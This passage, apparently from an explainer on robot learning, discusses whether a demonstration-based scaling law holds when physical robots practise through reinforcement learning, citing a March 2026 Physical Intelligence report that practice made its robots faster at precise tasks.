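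All of these robots learned only by copying demonstrations, so the law may not apply when a physical robot practises a task through reinforcement learning. Physical Intelligence reported in March 2026 that a few hours of such practice made its robots faster at precise tasks. If practice also made them more reliable at 4 mm without millions of demonstrations, it would help robot hands in the way that automatic checks helped AI with mathematics.
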